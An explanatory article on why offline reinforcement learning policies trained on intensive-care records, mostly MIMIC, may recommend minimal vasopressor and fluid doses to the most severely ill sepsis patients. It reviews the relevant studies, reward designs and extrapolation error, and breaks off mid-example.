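# Why offline reinforcement learning can recommend minimal doses to the sickest intensive-care patients

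## How is a dosing policy learned from hospital records?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer derives a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, without testing new decisions. Since 2016, researchers have applied it to intensive care records, mostly to work out how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. Some of the resulting rules recommend little or no drug for the most severely ill patients, whom clinicians treat most heavily. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described this tendency and attributed it to a gap in the records.

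### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs then receive too little blood. Besides giving antibiotics for the infection, clinicians treat the low pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of blood in circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels that have widened too far. In septic shock, fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality at this stage above 40 per cent.

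The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international treatment guideline (2026) suggests giving patients in shock at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and a vasopressor if their blood pressure stays low. Staff then adjust the vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure near 65 mm Hg. They start with norepinephrine. If its dose keeps climbing, the guideline suggests adding vasopressin, and if that still fails, epinephrine. The dose therefore depends on how badly the circulation has failed, and a patient whose vessels barely react may need many times what another patient needs to reach the same pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022) plotted average doses against severity in their cohort and found that clinicians' doses of both fluid and vasopressors rose with severity.

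The evidence for much of this practice is weak. The campaign rates the evidence for the 30 mL/kg figure as low certainty and the evidence for moving from fluids to vasopressors as very low. After the initial volume, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. This uncertainty is a large part of the appeal of reinforcement learning here. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) preferred it to ordinary supervised learning because medicine has no agreed correct dose to train a model on, whereas the records do show who survived.

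The usual measure of severity, or acuity, is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, nervous system, circulation, liver, clotting, kidneys), for a total between 0 and 24. Most of the points come from measurements such as bilirubin for the liver or platelets for clotting, but the circulation points depend mainly on treatment. In the scoring table in *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), low blood pressure without any drug earns one point. Two or more points require drug support, and norepinephrine above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute earns all four. A patient who has received none of the listed drugs during the scoring period therefore cannot score above 21, however ill, so some of the link between high scores and heavy treatment comes from how the score is defined.

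A revised score, SOFA-2, followed in 2025; *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* describes it as slightly better than the original at separating survivors from non-survivors. Research on sepsis dosing developed using the original SOFA. Some studies instead use SAPS II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score), which combines the worst physiological values from the first 24 hours in intensive care with age, type of admission and certain chronic diseases to estimate the risk of dying in hospital. Unlike SOFA, which can track a patient from day to day, SAPS II gives one figure for the whole stay.

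### From charts to states and doses

Most of the learned policies come from the records of one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the release of data on 53,423 intensive-care stays by 38,597 adults from 2001 to 2012, including infusions, laboratory results, roughly hourly vital signs and survival. A successor from the same hospital, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 stays by 65,366 people. Both databases record routine care, so the treatments were not assigned at random and the data were not collected for use by learning algorithms.

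Raghu and colleagues processed these records in a typical way. They selected 17,898 MIMIC-III patients who met the standard criteria for sepsis and kept the period from 24 hours before its onset to 48 hours after. They divided that period into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient, and averaged or summed what staff had recorded in each. Each window became a list of 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure, lactate, urine output and the SOFA score. This list is the *state*, the patient's condition as the algorithm receives it. Other groups use slightly different lists, with 47 measurements for Gottesman and colleagues and 38 for Huang and colleagues. Some groups compress the lists further. The AI Clinician of 2018, the best-known system of this kind, assigned each window to one of 750 clusters.

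Most studies have kept the four-hour window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies published between 2017 and 2025, ten of which used only four-hour steps. The main alternative is hourly steps, which *medR* (2026) uses with the newer MIMIC-IV data.

An *action* is the treatment in one window. Researchers reduce it to two quantities, the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor rate, and divide each into five levels. For each drug, level 0 means none was given, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of its non-zero doses in the records. This makes a grid of 25 possible treatments. *medR* still uses a grid of this size.

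Huang and colleagues worked out which doses the quartile labels represent. In the table below, vasopressor rates are in micrograms of norepinephrine-equivalent per kilogram per minute, and fluids are in millilitres per four hours. The last column gives Sun and Tang's fixed cut-points for fluid, converted to a four-hour step. Their vasopressor cut-points match the quartile ones.

| Level | Vasopressor | Fluid (quartiles) | Fluid (fixed cut-points) |
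|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | up to 0.08 | up to 50 | under 500 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 50 to 152 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 152 to 500 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 189.08 | 500 to 10,000 | 2,000 and over |

The top vasopressor level spans a factor of 420. Its upper end looks more like a charting error than a dose anyone gave, and the MIMIC-IV documentation warns that the data may contain implausible values. Even without the outliers, a recommendation of level 4 leaves the clinician to choose any dose from 0.45 upwards, the range in which doses for the sickest patients are decided. Studies also define fluid levels differently. Four hundred millilitres is level 3 under the quartiles but level 1 under the fixed cut-points, so a policy that recommends "low fluid" in one study may be recommending a fairly ordinary amount by the standards of another.

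Clinicians choose some treatments in the grid much more often than others. In the cohort of *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave no vasopressor about 85 per cent of the time, and neither drug about 25 per cent of the time. Twenty of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor, and together they account for only the remaining 15 per cent or so.

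### Rewards and Q-values

The algorithm also needs a measure of success. A *reward* is a number attached to each window, and the aim of learning is to make the total over a patient's stay as large as possible on average. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. For the windows in between they used smaller amounts:

$$r = -0.025 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}) \;-\; 0.125 \cdot \Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2 \tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

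Here Δ is the change from one window to the next, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, which keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. If a patient's SOFA score falls by one point and lactate falls by one unit, the reward for that window is 0.125 + 1.52, or about 1.65. Lactate clearly affects these intermediate rewards more than SOFA does, because SOFA would have to change by 16 points in four hours to match the lactate term's maximum. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants so that the intermediate terms would not outweigh the reward for survival.

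The formula includes vasopressor dose only through the SOFA score. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor has one SOFA point for circulation. Norepinephrine above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute raises that to four, and if nothing else changes, the three extra points lower the reward by 0.375. A three-point fall once the drug stops raises it by the same amount. The penalty is small compared with the reward of 15 for survival, but it counts slightly against starting the drug. Simpler schemes avoid this penalty because their rewards depend only on the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues assign a reward only at the end, based on whether the patient survived or died, and Sun and Tang give 100 for survival and 0 otherwise.

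A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a treatment. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a clinical protocol, with the difference that it can take far more details of the individual patient into account. The clinician policy is the one that produced the records, with all its variation between doctors. To find a better one, most of these studies estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value of a treatment in a state is the total future reward to expect after giving that treatment now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

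$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\middle|\, s, a \right]$$

Here $s$ is the patient's current state, $a$ is the treatment being considered, and the asterisk marks the best achievable value. The reward for the coming window is $r$, and the patient's next state is $s'$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible next states and rewards, since two patients in the same state may respond differently to the same dose. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones; Sun and Tang set it to 0.99 for learning.

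The term $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$ is the highest Q-value among all the treatments $a'$ available in the next state $s'$. The equation therefore values today's treatment on the assumption that every later treatment will be the best one available. For the patient whose window earned 1.65, if the highest of the 25 Q-values in the next state is 9, the value of today's treatment, judging from this one case, is 1.65 + 0.99 × 9, or 10.56. The maximum covers all 25 treatments, including any that clinicians never gave to patients in state $s'$, so the 9 could belong to a dose that no such patient received.

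The true Q-values are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts with arbitrary values and improves them step by step. Raghu and colleagues used a neural network that takes the 48 measurements as input and has 25 outputs, one for each treatment. Each recorded step consisted of the state, the treatment given, the reward, and the next state. For each step, they computed the right-hand side of the equation using the network's current estimates, then adjusted the network to move its output for the recorded treatment towards that value. They repeated this for 80,000 batches of 32 steps. To limit overestimates, they used one network to pick the best next treatment and a second, periodically updated copy to estimate its Q-value. After training, the policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

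Each recorded step corrects the network's output only for the treatment the patient received. The outputs for the other 24 treatments in that state change only because all the outputs depend on shared parts of the network.

### Learning without trying, and what the records support

An overestimate would matter less in a video game, because the program would try the overrated move, lose, and lower its estimate. Clinicians cannot ethically withhold norepinephrine from a patient in shock to find out whether an algorithm's estimate was too high. Huang and colleagues rule out such online learning in health care on grounds of safety and ethics. The policy therefore has to be learned offline, from existing records, and an estimate that starts out wrong for lack of data can stay wrong. Researchers even have to use the old records to estimate how well the finished policy would perform, which is called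 off-policy evaluation.

A Q-value's reliability therefore depends on whether the records contain that treatment for patients in a similar state. If they do, the treatment is *supported* in that state. If they rarely or never do, it is an *unsupported action*, also called an out-of-distribution action. Support always depends on both the treatment and the patient's state. Giving no vasopressor is the most common choice in the records overall and is well supported for a patient with mild sepsis, but it may have no support for a patient with a SOFA score of 18.

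Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas used a count to define this in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark with 715 patient states derived from MIMIC-III. They call a treatment admissible in a state only if it occurs there more than a set number of times. Software for such benchmarks is usually written on the assumption that every treatment is available in every state, so they gave inadmissible treatments the average effect of the admissible ones. An algorithm therefore can't gain anything in the benchmark by choosing a dose that the records lack, but it has no such protection when it learns directly from real records.

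Counting works when there are 715 states, but with 48 continuous measurements, practically every patient-window is unique, and a strict count would leave each state with one supported treatment. Researchers instead estimate how likely clinicians would have been to give each treatment to a similar patient. Sun and Tang estimate this from the treatments given in the most similar recorded states, and they exclude treatments whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. No principle determines the threshold, and they tried eight values. Support here is a matter of degree and depends on which patients the researcher considers similar.

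### Few severe patients, and hardly any untreated ones

The records lack data on the sickest patients in two ways. First, there are few such patients. Raghu and colleagues found that their policy departed from the clinicians' for patients with SOFA scores above 15. They attributed this to very few data points, without giving a count, and advised against relying on the model for that group. Second, almost none of the severe patients went without treatment, so untreated cases would be scarce even if the records included many more severe patients. Gottesman and colleagues pointed to this second shortage when they noted the absence of data on high-acuity patients who received no drug.

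If a research group adds a thousand stays with SOFA scores above 15 from another hospital that follows the same guideline, the Q-values for high vasopressor doses will become more precise because they are estimated from many more outcomes. The data will still contain almost no severe patients who received zero vasopressor, because clinicians at the second hospital also started norepinephrine when blood pressure fell. The network must therefore infer the value of withholding treatment from other doses or from healthier people, and the resulting mistakes are called extrapolation error. Collecting more of the same records does very little to reduce this error. A small unit that had varied its doses widely among severe patients would produce noisier estimates but provide some evidence on every dose.

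## Do learned policies really recommend the least treatment for the sickest patients?

Some have, but the direct evidence is a mismatch that Raghu and colleagues plotted in 2017 and an observation that Gottesman and colleagues described in one paragraph in 2018. Both groups used the same Boston records, and neither reported how many patients were involved. Several later policies recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, in one case even for patients in their last hours of life. But most of these studies report averages over all patients, and a policy can raise the average dose while lowering it for the small group of sickest patients.

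### The reports of 2017 and 2018

Raghu and colleagues divided the time windows in their test set into three groups by SOFA score: below 5, 5 to 15, and above 15. For each group, they plotted how often clinicians chose each of the 25 treatments and how often the network recommended it. Up to a score of 15, the two plots looked alike, since clinicians usually gave no vasopressor and the network usually recommended none. Above 15, clinicians used vasopressors much more often, and the network's recommendations no longer matched their choices.

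Raghu and colleagues do not say whether the network recommended more or less treatment than clinicians gave. They write in the caption to the grids that it learned to prescribe vasopressors sparingly. This would fit with lower doses than clinicians gave at high scores, but the remark covers all three groups. A network can also differ from clinicians by choosing a different combination, such as more fluid and less vasopressor.

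They then compared each recommended dose with the dose the patient had received, and plotted hospital deaths against the difference. Among patients with medium scores, mortality was lowest when the two doses matched and rose as the difference grew. Among patients with high scores, those who had received the recommended dose did not have the lowest mortality. This is a reason to distrust the policy for scores above 15, as Raghu and colleagues concluded, but it does not show that the recommended doses were too low. They had also excluded everyone who received no intravenous fluid, which limited what the network could learn about going without treatment.

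Gottesman and colleagues applied what they call a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to 19,275 MIMIC-III patients and found that the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores, which "makes little sense from a clinical perspective". They offer this as an example of why learned policies need careful evaluation, but give no graph, dose or cut-off for "very high". "Minimal" might mean neither drug, or the lowest level of each.

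The two reports are not independent. Gottesman and colleagues prepared their data as Raghu and colleagues had, and Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Celi co-wrote both papers, so the 2018 observation may well describe the same kind of policy as the 2017 grids.

Retraining may also change what a policy recommends. In a separate experiment, Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this four times from different random starting points. The repeats agreed with the first policy on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, give or take 5. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. These percentages may not apply to Raghu's network, because the clustering was much cruder. Still, a policy from one training run could recommend low doses at high SOFA scores when a policy from another does not, and neither report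 shows how much the doses for severe patients varied between runs.

### Later plots of dose against severity

Huang and colleagues plot average doses against severity, which is the right kind of comparison. However, their proposed policy has a safeguard against rarely logged doses, so its recommendations do not show what an algorithm without that safeguard would do.

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, plotted doses against SAPS II scores for clinicians and for their own policy, which predicts treatments from a desired outcome instead of estimating Q-values. The plot can show whether that policy's doses rise with severity as much as clinicians' doses do. It cannot confirm the older observation because it has no curve for an ordinary Q-learning policy trained on the same patients. Citing these two papers as further evidence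 of the pattern therefore still means relying largely on the paragraph from 2018.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

If the best-known sepsis policy erred, it erred towards too much vasopressor. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed the policy on 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. On average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave. Patients in the test units received a vasopressor 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given one 30 per cent of the time. When the vasopressor dose differed from the recommendation, clinicians had given less in three cases out of four. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

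These figures cover all patients, very few of whom were extremely ill. The average SOFA score at the start was 6.4 in the test units, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one admission in a hundred would have started above 15. The real share may be higher, since patients can worsen after admission. If 2 per cent of the windows came from such patients, and the policy withheld vasopressors in all of them, the overall share of windows with vasopressors would drop by at most two percentage points, too little to notice in a rise from 17 to 30 per cent. The policy could therefore undertreat the sickest patients even though the average shows that it doesn't undertreat everyone.

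Komorowski and colleagues also made two choices that distinguish their policy from the earlier ones. First, they excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training records, so the policy could not pick a treatment that clinicians had almost never tried in a given state. This removes many of the options that Gottesman and colleagues suspected of causing the problem. Second, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment clinicians had withdrawn, because decisions at that stage no longer aim at survival. They counted a patient as withdrawn from treatment if the patient had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data period, and died within the next 24 hours.

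Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, suspected that the policy nonetheless undertreated patients. They first suspected this because a policy of never giving either drug had scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models in the 2018 paper. They rebuilt the system from its published description, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both drugs, and shortened the windows from four hours to one. They then plotted the recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the 65 mm Hg target much of the time, and the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment.

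Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on a small and unusual part of the data. Jeter and colleagues had kept only patients who received both drugs, which removed many of the cases that bear on whether to start a drug at all. Komorowski and colleagues also called the example cherry-picked. The patient's clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests circumstances that the chart did not record.

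The objections to the example are sound. One patient cannot show a tendency, and the recommendations did not come from the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues chose this patient to illustrate low blood pressure, and they did not compare recommended doses across SOFA scores.

The reply's positive evidence is less complete. Komorowski and colleagues note that a policy biased towards no treatment would mostly have recommended neither drug, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That answers the charge of general undertreatment, but it is the same average as before. They also report that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5 per cent of patients or fewer had received it. A treatment can meet a minimum of five cases and still be rare, since five cases among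 200 is 2.5 per cent. Komorowski and colleagues do not say how ill the patients in those 237 states were or whether the recommended doses were high or low.

### Vasopressors in the last hours of life

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, looked more directly at the sickest patients and found the opposite of the 2018 observation. They too used MIMIC-III, but with hourly steps and only three levels of each drug. They used nine possible treatments instead of 25 so that the data would cover each one reasonably well. They also used a simple physical model of the heart and arteries to estimate unmeasured features of each patient's circulation, and added these estimates to the patient's state.

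When the records of patients who died were aligned by hours until death, the learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors in near-death states, and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave vasopressors only about 40 per cent of the time, and that share fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The networks also assigned the highest risk of death to giving these patients no treatment. The policies recommended fluids about as often as clinicians gave them.

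Nanayakkara and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the training method. Their standard procedure showed the networks extra examples of death and near-death, which might have exaggerated the value of treatment. The policies still favoured vasopressors when the researchers sampled patients at random, when they used another algorithm, and when they counted a recommendation only if several separately trained networks agreed. The result held in both training and validation patients. It is far better documented than the observation it contradicts, although both come from MIMIC-III.

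The comparison with clinicians is harder to interpret. Some of the fall in vasopressor use before death probably reflects decisions by families and doctors to stop life support, and the training data did not record those decisions. The policy's rewards depended on survival and organ function, so nothing in them favored stopping. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore do not conclude that clinicians were undertreating.

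Withdrawn treatment may also help to explain why Nanayakkara and colleagues' policies favoured vasopressors so strongly. When clinicians stop a patient's vasopressor at the end of life, the records show a severely ill patient who went untreated and soon died. Komorowski and colleagues removed such patients, but Nanayakkara and colleagues do not list withdrawal of treatment among their exclusions. Nearly all of these patients died without vasopressors, so an algorithm trained on their records would learn to avoid withholding the drug. That lesson would be partly false, because clinicians had stopped treatment when they already expected death. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not test this explanation, but others could by retraining the networks without these patients.

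Their results also complicate the idea that untreated severe patients are almost absent from the records. If clinicians gave vasopressors in about 40 per cent of near-death windows, they gave none in the other 60 per cent. How rare these patients are depends partly on how severity is measured. Hours left to live can only be calculated afterwards, and some dying patients have a fairly moderate SOFA score. A very high SOFA score partly reflects the treatment itself, so fewer untreated patients reach one. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that clinicians' use of vasopressors rose with SOFA but did not clearly follow blood pressure, whereas the learned policies recommended the drugs much more often as pressure fell.

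### Other policies that increased treatment

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compares recommendations for patients without sepsis, with sepsis and with septic shock. Clinicians gave more fluid and used vasopressors more often in each successive group, and the learned policy showed the same pattern. Its algorithm could not recommend a vasopressor in any state where the records contained none. If the same limit applied to withholding the drug, the policy could not have chosen no vasopressor in states where every patient received one. The septic shock group also includes many patients with SOFA scores well below 15, and the diagnosis requires a vasopressor, so a policy could treat the group heavily on average and still recommend minimal doses to its sickest patients.

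In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learned policy again used vasopressors slightly more than clinicians did. In the first two hours after sepsis onset, clinicians gave one to 10.7 per cent of patients, and the policy would have given one to 14.1 per cent. In the next two hours, the figures were 11.8 and 13.7 per cent. The policy's fluid doses were about the same as the clinicians'. These figures too are averages, and they cover a period in which most patients needed no vasopressor.

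Some learned policies have recommended too much treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes a way to find suspicious recommendations by looking for patients whose predicted outcome under the learned policy is much better than their actual outcome. One such patient had a benign hospital course, yet the policy recommended restarting both drugs at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid overload. Gottesman and colleagues found that when intubation was the only treatment their algorithm could choose, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

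The set of available treatments can therefore change whether an algorithm errs toward too much or too little treatment. An algorithm that recognises a very sick patient and has only one way to intervene may overuse it, while one with 25 dose combinations can choose from many that were rarely tried. This limits what a study of one yes-or-no decision can show about a full range of doses.

### When to start vasopressin

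In the largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They used records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then applied the policy to 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of these patients, while clinicians gave it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for clinicians.

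The table compares clinicians with the rule in the three outside datasets: MIMIC-IV, the multi-hospital eICU database, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). SOFA scores and norepinephrine doses (in micrograms per kilogram per minute) are medians at the start of vasopressin.

| Records | Patients | Started on vasopressin (clinicians / rule) | SOFA score (clinicians / rule) | Norepinephrine (clinicians / rule) |
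|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1,485 / 2,649 | 10 / 10 | 0.28 / 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 179 / 813 | 13 / 11 | 0.68 / 0.35 |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 1,522 / 5,422 | 7 / 6 | 0.60 / 0.20 |

SOFA scores were lower under the rule because it starts vasopressin in many more patients, and usually before they deteriorate as far. The lower scores do not mean that it denied the drug to sicker patients. In the eICU records, a quarter of the patients had a SOFA score of 15 or more when clinicians started them on vasopressin. Under the rule, three-quarters of starts came at a score of 13 or below.

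This is good evidence that offline reinforcement learning does not always recommend less treatment, and it comes from hundreds of hospitals, unlike most of the sepsis work. But it hardly tests the claim about minimal doses. The rule could never recommend leaving a patient without any vasopressor, because every patient was already on norepinephrine, and it did not set the dose of norepinephrine or vasopressin. The records also included many patients who received vasopressin and many who did not, so the algorithm had far more evidence on both choices than it would have on withholding all vasopressors in severe shock.

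The results also depend on the reward, which Kalimouttou and colleagues based on survival and changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. When they weighted every component equally, or used two-hour steps instead of hourly ones, the association between following the rule and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the rule recommends more vasopressin is therefore stronger than the evidence that patients would benefit from it.

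### Insulin, diuretics and the newest sepsis studies

For other drugs, the question appears to be open. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) assembled 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and trained several policies on them. They mainly report each policy's estimated value and how accurately a model could predict clinicians' decisions. They do not compare the insulin doses recommended for more and less severely ill patients.

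A finding for insulin would not carry over directly to sepsis. Frost and Harris based the reward on the next blood glucose measurement, so a poor dose soon produces a poor reward, whereas in many sepsis studies the main reward comes only at the end of the stay. Frost and Harris also removed changes of more than 5.5 units an hour from the decisions that the policies learned from, which keeps the policies from choosing extreme adjustments. Lee and colleagues (2025) applied offline reinforcement learning to loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys excrete more fluid. Severity is harder to define there, since a very ill patient with low blood pressure may need the diuretic stopped, and a low dose for the sickest could be correct.

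Sepsis researchers are still using old methods alongside new ones. Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, used the same type of network as Raghu and colleagues had nine years earlier, so the behaviour of that design at high severity still matters. *ClinSDT* (2026), tested on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, reports as its main result a consistent improvement over earlier methods in simulated treatment. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026), tested on MIMIC-III and eICU, mainly reports high treatment accuracy. Neither result shows what dose a patient with a SOFA score of 18 would receive. Milder cases dominate any overall accuracy score, so a policy can score well while failing in the rare severe cases.

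*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how critical-care physicians respond to AI advice, reports the estimated advantage of the recommended treatments over the clinicians' own, both overall and by case complexity. But complexity is not the same as severity, and an estimated advantage does not show whether the policy recommended more or less of a drug.

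A research group could test this directly without new patients by training an ordinary Q-network on MIMIC-IV a few dozen times and plotting the recommended dose of each drug at every SOFA score beside the dose clinicians gave. The plot should also show the number of patients at each score and the spread between training runs. The group should then repeat it without the SOFA circulation points that depend on treatment, and with and without the patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn life support.

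## Why can missing cases push the recommended dose down?

A policy that always picks the treatment with the highest Q-value needs a Q-value for every treatment in every state, including treatments that no similar patient received. The records contain no outcomes that could correct those values. Very sick patients often die whatever clinicians do, so the treatments they received have low Q-values, and an untried treatment can have a higher one. Gottesman and colleagues explained the minimal doses in their own experiment this way. Other research on offline learning supports the mechanism but also shows that missing cases can leave the recommended dose unchanged or raise it.

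### Gottesman's argument

Most patients with a high SOFA score receive aggressive treatment, and many of them die because they are so ill. The Q-values of aggressive treatment in these states are therefore low. A Q-value reflects how often such patients die, whether or not the drugs help them, so the low values are not a mistake. The records contain no severe patients who went untreated, so no deaths lower the Q-value of withholding treatment. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that an option clinicians rarely or never tried can then rank above treatments with known poor outcomes.

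This argument works only if the algorithm assigns the untried option a higher value than treatment, a premise the paper leaves unstated. A lack of data does not by itself make an option look good. Later in the paper, Gottesman and colleagues warn that algorithms can become too optimistic about rare treatments "or in some cases, pessimistic". An algorithm that was too pessimistic about withholding vasopressors would keep recommending them. The effect on the dose therefore depends on how the algorithm estimates the missing value.

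### A table with an empty cell

The simplest algorithm stores its Q-values in a table, with one cell for each combination of state and treatment. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 200 patients were in a certain severe state, all 200 received a high vasopressor dose, and 120 of them died. The only reward comes at the end, +15 for survival and −15 for death, and there is no discounting. The Q-value of the high dose is then

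$$0.4 \times 15 + 0.6 \times (-15) = -3$$

No patient in this state went without a vasopressor, so the cell for zero dose keeps its initial value. If that value was 0, zero dose scores higher than the high dose and the policy recommends no drug. If 90 per cent of these patients would have died without the drug, the true value of zero dose is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−15), or −12, and following the policy would kill 60 more of the 200 patients.

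Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that Q-learning with a table and a fixed set of records finds the best policy for an altered problem. In that problem, any treatment missing from the records immediately ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that treatment's starting value in the table. In the example, giving zero dose would end the patient's stay with a reward of 0, halfway between the rewards for survival and death.

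In this example, the error would appear in the sickest patients because an untried dose with a starting value of 0 ranks above the recorded treatment only if more than half of the treated patients die. In a mild state where 5 per cent die, the recorded treatment is worth 13.5, so the untried dose ranks well below it. Of the patients Raghu and colleagues studied, 13 per cent died, which makes the average outcome worth about +11 on this scale. A starting value of 0 is therefore pessimistic for most patients and optimistic only for those at high risk of death.

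A cell with one patient in it can be as misleading as an empty one. In the simplest case, a single choice between several options with uncertain rewards, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that picking the option with the best recorded average can fail even when nearly all the records come from the best option. This is because a rarely tried option can have a high average by luck. Suppose clinicians had tried ten unusual dose combinations in the severe state, each on one patient, and each carried a 90 per cent risk of death. The chance that at least one of the ten patients survived is 65 per cent. A survivor's dose combination would have a Q-value of +15, far above the usual treatment's −3.

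### Different rewards, different dose

The same 200 patients lead to the opposite recommendation if survival earns 1 and death earns 0. The high dose is then worth 0.4, while the empty cell still holds 0, the value of certain death, so the policy recommends the high dose. It also does so if the rewards stay at +15 and −15 but every cell starts at −15.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) works out the general effect of shifting rewards in tasks where every step gives a reward. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, but it does change what an algorithm learns from limited data, because raising all the rewards has the same effect as starting from lower Q-values. Untried actions then look worse than recorded ones, so the policy avoids them. Lowering all the rewards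 makes untried actions look better.

Sun and colleagues tested adding a constant to every reward in offline learning on simulated robots, using two algorithms that already discourage untried actions. A positive constant improved performance and a negative one worsened it. Sepsis researchers could not simply copy the method, because a bonus in every four-hour window would also favour longer stays. Raising only the final rewards avoids most of that problem.

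Sepsis studies score death differently. In a table that starts at 0, an untried dose would be worth as much as an even chance of survival under the rewards used by Raghu and colleagues, or under the +1 and −1 used in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Under Sun and Tang's rewards, where death earns 0, it would be worth as little as certain death. Two studies could therefore use the same patients and algorithm and still disagree about the sickest patients.

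### What a network learns from healthier patients

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a neural network also starts with values close to 0 everywhere. But because its outputs share weights instead of being stored in separate cells, training on other patients changes the value it assigns to leaving a severely ill patient untreated.

A very simple network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that it can only add a term for the patient's state to a term for the dose:

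$$Q(s,a) = v(s) + d(a)$$

Here $v(s)$ measures how well patients in state $s$ do in general, and $d(a)$ measures how much better or worse they do with dose $a$. Suppose the invented records also include mild patients, of whom 5 per cent died without a vasopressor and 20 per cent died with a high dose. The value is 13.5 for zero dose and 9 for a high dose, a difference of 4.5 in favour of zero dose. The drug may not have caused this difference, since clinicians probably gave it to the mild patients who worried them most.

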